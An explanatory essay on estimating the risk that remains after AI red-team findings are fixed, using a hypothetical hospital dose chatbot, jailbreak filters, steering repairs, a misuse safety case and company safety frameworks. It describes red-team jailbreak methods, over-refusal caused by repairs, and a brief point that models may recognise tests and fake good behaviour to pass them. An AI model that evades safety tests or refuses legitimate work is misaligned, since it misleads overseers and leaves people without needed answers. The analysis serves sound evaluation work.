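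A real fix can also be too narrow. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) trained filters on one successful example of each of several jailbreak strategies, plus machine-written imitations. The best filter cut the success rate more than 240-fold for new attempts of the same kind, but only about 15-fold for unseen variants. A developer that tested only attempts of the same kind would have overestimated the filter's protection against slightly changed methods by a factor of about sixteen.

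The opposite fault is a fix that blocks too much. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected 50 harmful answers from each of several open models and tried to repair them by steering, which pushes a model's internal signals towards refusal while it runs. For each failure they tested the original prompt and 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. They also tested ten harmless prompts that shared its structure or its alarming words. Three of their 16 combinations of model and method show how differently a repair can turn out:

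| Model and steering method | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts not refused, before and after | Change on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 40.1%, 92.5% | 98.6%, 94.2% | −4.9 points |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 31.2%, 81.5% | 97.1%, 70.8% | −0.1 points |
| Gemma 4B, AST | 18.2%, 87.1% | 98.8%, 28.4% | −17.2 points |

The Llama repair is the most instructive because a developer that tested only the model's general knowledge would have seen no damage, although the model refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts near the fault. These are small models and an unusual kind of repair, so the percentages are weak evidence about retraining a large one, but the testing method carries over easily. For the hospital, the harmless prompts to test would be questions that give the weight in kilograms, or that mention pounds for something other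 than a dose.

Wrong refusals can also hurt patients. If the repaired chatbot refused 3 per cent of 20,000 legitimate dose questions, nurses would have to find 600 answers elsewhere, perhaps by calculating doses in their heads. The supplier should estimate that harm separately and not treat every refusal as safe.

*ARES* (2026), which describes an automated system for finding and repairing faults, reports that the rate at which red-teaming discovered failures fell from 63.5 to 4.3 per cent after one round of repair. According to the paper, many of the remaining failures were ambiguous cases, and trying to remove them typically makes a model refuse far too much. The fall shows that this method of attack now finds far fewer failures. It does not prove that the repair was comprehensive, as the paper claims, because a different attacker might still find many.

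Retests therefore need cases that the engineers have never seen and that are written or sampled in the same way as before. The judge and the scoring rule should also stay the same because, as Kaur points out, changing them can change the measured rate even when the chatbot hasn't changed.

### The estimate for the hospital

Suppose the supplier sends 600 fresh dose questions to the repaired chatbot and a pharmacist finds no wrong answers. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5 per cent. The supplier can now estimate the remaining harm:

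expected harms = uses × share in the affected category × failure rate after the fix × chance that no one catches the error

The hospital expects 1,000,000 uses in a year. With 2 per cent of them in the category, and staff who catch 90 per cent of wrong doses before a child receives one, the result is:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 10

The estimate is 20,000 dose questions, at most about 100 wrong answers, and at most about 10 errors that nobody catches. Counting every uncaught error as a harm is cautious, since a wrong dose will not harm every child. But the 10 is an upper bound on the expected number, and the actual number varies by chance. If the expected number were 10, about one year in 20 would have more than 15 uncaught errors.

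The same estimate can sound reassuring or alarming depending on whether it is stated per use or per year. If 10 uncaught errors are expected in a year of one million uses, the chance that any one use leads to an uncaught error is one in 100,000, but the chance of at least one during the year is above 99.99 per cent. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that the Act doesn't specify which event's probability a provider should estimate.

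They also warn against assuming that a failure nobody has observed has zero probability. A supplier that reasoned this way would have a motive to test as little as possible, because 0 failures in 10 cases would give the same perfect result as 0 in 600. Using the upper bound removes that motive, because ten clean cases give a bound of 26 per cent, which raises the estimate from 10 uncaught errors to more than 500.

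The total also doesn't show how dangerous the errors are. Suppose a tenth of the dose questions concern drugs like morphine, and so did 60 of the 600 test cases. Sixty answers without an error give an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the error rate for those drugs. At that rate, 2,000 questions would produce about 100 errors, and if 10 per cent went uncaught, about 10 would again remain. The test therefore doesn't rule out that all ten errors involve the most dangerous medicines. Running another 600 cases on those drugs alone would be a better use of the pharmacist's time than another 600 drawn from the whole category.

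### A finding in Spanish

All 600 cases were in English. An outside team now tests 200 dose questions in Spanish and finds 6 wrong answers, or 3 per cent. In the pilot sample, 10 of the 100 dose questions were in Spanish and the rest in English, so the supplier splits the category accordingly:

| | English | Spanish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose questions in a year | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
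| Failures in the test | 0 of 600 | 6 of 200 | |
| Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) | 0.50% | 5.83% | |
| Wrong answers at that rate | 90 | 117 | 207 |
| Uncaught by staff (10%) | 9 | 12 | 21 |

The upper estimate has risen from 10 to 21. Using the observed 3 per cent for Spanish would give 6 uncaught errors there and a total of 15. That total would be neither an upper estimate nor a best guess, because it adds a worst case for English to a best guess for Spanish. Pooling the tests gives six failures in 800 and an upper estimate of about 30, which is too high because Spanish makes up a quarter of the test cases but only a tenth of the questions.

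(Strictly, adding two 95 per cent bounds guarantees only 90 per cent confidence in the total. A supplier that wants 95 per cent overall can use a 97.5 per cent bound for each language, which gives about 24.)

The supplier should also ask how the outside team chose its questions. If the testers deliberately chose difficult ones, 3 per cent overstates the failure rate in ordinary Spanish use, and the calculation needs a second, representative sample.

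### Which inputs are measured

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 1,000,000 | Assumed, from the hospital's forecast |
| Share asking for a weight-based dose | 2% | Measured in the pilot; 1.6 to 2.4% |
| Spanish share of those | 10% | Measured, but from 10 questions in 100; 5 to 18% |
| Failure rates after the fix | At most 0.50% and 5.83% | Measured, provided the cases resemble real questions and the judge misses nothing |
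| Errors that staff catch | 90% | Assumed |

The last input is the weakest, and the result is very sensitive to it. If staff catch 80 per cent of errors instead of 90, the number of uncaught errors doubles to about 41.

Some evidence suggests that 90 per cent is possible. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, a reduction of about 88 per cent. But those reviewers were correcting drafts, which took clinicians an average of 4.5 minutes per note in one simulation. A nurse who asks a chatbot for a dose wants to save time and may not check the answer at all. The review also found that omissions may be especially hard to notice, so staff might catch a tenfold overdose but not notice that a warning about kidney disease is missing.

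Multiplying the inputs also assumes they are independent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists dependence between the steps of a scenario as one of the main obstacles to estimating AI risk. Here, dependence could easily make the risk higher than estimated. A fix tends to remove crude errors first, leaving the subtle ones that staff are least likely to catch. Staff may also be worse at catching errors in Spanish answers. If they catch only half of those errors, the upper estimate rises from 21 to 67.

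A table like this one also needs to include what nobody has tested. Huang proposes a ledger that sorts each safety requirement into one of three groups: established, addressed but not established, and unaddressed. In his study of a customer-service agent, four checks together flagged 407 of the 456 runs, and he does not count the other 49 as evidence that the agent followed the rules. The hospital's ledger would list a limit of one wrong answer per hundred dose questions as established for English, addressed but not established for Spanish, and unaddressed for a chatbot that accepts photographs of prescriptions.

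### Deliberate misuse

The hospital formula works for mistakes, but a failure rate per question is a poor measure of the danger from someone who wants forbidden help, because they can keep trying. That danger depends on how much effort they need to get past the safeguards, and whether they give up.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate residual risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in the paper covers a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. Novices here are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

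Experts write a set of requests that represent the path to the harm. Red-team members then try to get the protected assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how many each person succeeds with and how long it takes. Bans would make the results erratic, so testers who would have been banned keep their accounts and the developer adds time to their score instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban. The results form a curve for each tester that relates hours of effort to answers obtained.

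An "uplift model" turns these curves into risk. For any version of the assistant, the expected yearly damage is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The red team's results enter through p:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

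Someone who needs r answers and could get Q per day from an unprotected assistant would need r/Q days. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, so the same chance of success takes longer to reach. The uplift, or extra risk from the assistant, is the resulting risk minus the risk without the assistant.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 novices a year make an attempt and each needs 40 answers. Without safeguards, they could get two answers a day and finish in 20 days. The red team needed 60 extra days to get the same answers past the safeguards, for a total of 80. If 30 per cent of novices would persist for 20 days but only 5 per cent for 80, then 15 a year would get all the answers from the unprotected assistant and an average of 2.5 from the protected one. If one in ten of those who get the answers succeeds, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from 1.5 to 0.25 a year.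 If 0.1 successes a year would be expected even if the assistant didn't exist, the uplift falls from 1.4 to 0.15.

One published jailbreak could wipe out most of this benefit by cutting the 60 days to almost nothing. The hypothetical developer therefore follows three policies:

- It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a set threshold.
- It keeps the red team working after release, with access to the same forums and black markets that novices could use.
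- It strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month of learning that the risk is heading above the threshold.

In an example simulation, a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. Responding within one month would therefore be fast enough in that simulation, but far too slow for a harm that takes a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave that faster case unsolved.

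The developer also tries to keep the red team's results from overstating how well the safeguards work. It pays testers large sums for success, hires nobody who owns shares in the company, and trains the safeguards on the red team's inputs only through routine patching, so that they don't "overfit" to those testers.

The method is valuable because it connects a red team's work to a decision. Its weakness is that it depends on numbers red-teaming can't supply. Experts have to guess how many people make an attempt each year and how long they would persist, and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, such as the assumption that the assistant changes only the time required, but say that a developer can choose values that err towards overstating the risk. Too much caution is also a problem, because evaluations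 that keep "crying wolf" burden companies unnecessarily.

The safety case relies partly on the claim that models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That claim is weaker now because models recognise tests more often, so a developer would need new evidence for it. Clymer and colleagues' other reason, that a model with bad goals would be unlikely to want to help novices, doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

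### Numbers and risk matrices

Many organisations would record the hospital's fault in a severity–likelihood matrix instead. One axis runs from minor to catastrophic harm and the other from rare to frequent, and the colour of each cell shows the priority. The pharmacists might place the fault under "serious" and "rare", with "rare" defined as 1 to 100 uncaught errors per million uses.

That cell would contain the first estimate of 10, the revised 21, and the 67 that results if staff miss half of the Spanish errors, so the outside team's discovery would change nothing in the matrix. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) dismisses heat maps and symmetric matrices as ineffective. It cites a minimum standard from the risk analyst Cox, called weak consistency, which requires every risk in a matrix's top category to be numerically larger than every risk in its bottom category.

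This standard is not neutral, because it measures risk as probability times severity. Suppose a hospital colours every fault that could kill someone red, however unlikely, and every fault that causes only nausea green. A one-in-a-billion chance of death is then red, while thousands of cases of nausea are green. Measured by probability times severity, the green risk may well be larger, so the matrix fails Cox's test. But the hospital may have intended to put severity first. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act does the same, since it bans some practices without asking how often they cause harm. Multiplying probability by severity would class an extreme but very unlikely harm as minimal.

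Scoring each risk doesn't avoid the problem. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts rate likelihood and severity and a formula combines the ratings. It lists several formulas, including a plain average and one that gives severity extra weight. The choice of formula can reverse the ranking of two risks. A fault with likelihood 0.2 and severity 0.9 ranks above one rated 0.5 on both if the supplier averages the ratings (0.55 against 0.50), but below it if the supplier multiplies them (0.18 against 0.25).

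Matrices are still useful where severity has no natural unit. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission said that effects on fundamental rights couldn't be quantified, at least not in money. People can still agree that a wrongful arrest is worse than an unfair rejection by a hiring tool, and Gasiola and colleagues recommend ranking severity in this way. A sensible compromise for the hospital is to sort faults by severity on a simple scale and estimate the number of uncaught errors at each level. It can then use the matrix to decide which faults to address first and the estimates to check whether a fix has helped.

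### What company frameworks do with findings

The largest AI developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), these frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, instead of an acceptable level of risk. A threshold shows when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, but not how much risk remains once they are in place.

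The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 per cent means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50 per cent means moderate detail with important gaps, and 100 per cent means exemplary treatment. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33 per cent. Cohere had the lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

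Several criteria concern the path from a finding to an estimate:

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| New risks found by red-teaming trigger an update of the company's risk models | NVIDIA 10%, all others 0% |
| Measurable limits for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% | Anthropic and OpenAI 10%, all others 0% |
| Evidence that these safeguards meet the company's own thresholds | None above 25% |
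| Maximum acceptable risk expressed as probability times severity | All 0% |
| Defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | Ten of 12 at 50% or more |

The companies describe their decision-making process much better than they define how much risk is too much. xAI's framework comes close to setting a limit. It gives a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but no acceptable probability for it. Stelling and colleagues offer "<1% chance of >$500M economic damage per year" as an example of a complete statement.

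The row of zeros for red-teaming reflects the companies' documents, not their practice. All these companies may revise their risk models after a bad red-team result without having promised to. The criterion also counts for only 0.6 per cent of the total score, so it hardly affects the ranking. Companies score points for having a commitment, regardless of its quality. The report discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The assessment predates the version of Anthropic's framework published in February 2026.

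Still, a public commitment would let outsiders check whether a finding had changed anything. They usually can't do that now, as Casper and colleagues found when they looked for companies' responses to outside evaluations. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the frameworks' effectiveness in practice as "largely untested" and raises doubts about whether the commitments would hold under pressure.

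### Updating the estimate after release

Once nurses use the chatbot, the hospital can use their reports to confirm or correct the estimate. At the upper bounds, the hospital should see no more than about 21 wrong doses in the first 100,000 uses, and staff would catch 19 of them.

Suppose staff report 12 errors. If they report every error they catch, the chatbot gave about 13 wrong doses in all, well within the estimate. But busy people don't report everything. If staff report only one in four of the errors they catch, they caught 48, the chatbot made about 53, and about 5 went uncaught. That is about 53 uncaught errors per million uses, two and a half times the upper estimate. The same 12 reports are therefore consistent with a risk within the estimate or well above it, and a month with no reports may only mean that staff have stopped filling in the form.

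The hospital can settle the question by having a pharmacist check a random sample of all dose answers every month and follow up what staff did with the wrong ones. This measures the failure rate in real use. With enough wrong answers, it also replaces the assumed 90 per cent with a measured figure, which red-teaming cannot do.

Some incidents will fall outside the formula. If a patient bleeds because the chatbot missed an interaction with a herbal remedy, the supplier should add a new category, with its own share of uses and failure rate, rather than adjust the estimate for weight-based doses. It should also send the red team to look for similar faults. Few companies promise anything like this. Nine of the 12 frameworks scored 10 per cent or less on monitoring for new kinds of risk after release. Meta scored highest, with 63 per cent, partly because it says it will design new tests for threats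 it discovers later.

The same comparison works for society-wide risks, though more crudely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage while yearly harm figures show no change. That mismatch should prompt a review of the model, but it wouldn't prove the model wrong, because the harm may come later or be badly recorded. For the rarest catastrophes, there may be no yearly figures to compare.

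Estimates also become outdated when the system changes. Once the supplier moves the chatbot to a new language model, the 600 clean answers no longer show how it behaves, and the testers have to start again with new cases.

### Who accepts the remainder

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in safety-critical industries, a named person or body, often called the risk owner, decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The risk owner at the hospital's supplier has an upper estimate of 21 uncaught errors a year and several options. Switching off weight-based doses in Spanish would lower the estimate to 9, but 2,000 questions would go unanswered and some nurses would make their own mistakes. Repairing the Spanish version and getting 600 clean answers from it would bring the estimate back to about 10.

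AI companies are often vague about who has this job. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, only Microsoft scored 75 per cent on naming risk owners, and seven companies scored 10 per cent or less. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. The company's leaders can decide without the group, but a board committee can reverse their decisions.

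Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system makes the first judgement and usually chooses the method of calculation. It could therefore choose a method that makes the risk look low, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". Without any arithmetic error, the hospital's supplier could report a risk of zero (no failures observed in English), one in 100,000 per use, or 21 errors a year. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. It would also help to require the supplier to set its formula before the test, as it must already do with its metrics and thresholds.

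No formula can determine what level of risk is acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) notes that neither Article 9 nor the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST defines "acceptable", and that NIST deliberately leaves the definition to organisations, regulators and the norms of each sector. The paper distinguishes social acceptance from ethical acceptability. People may tolerate a risk that nobody could justify to those who bear it. The hospital's staff might accept 21 errors in a million uses from a tool that saves them hours. But more than half of those errors could come from the 10% of dose questions that are asked in Spanish, and the families affected may not agree that the risk is acceptable.
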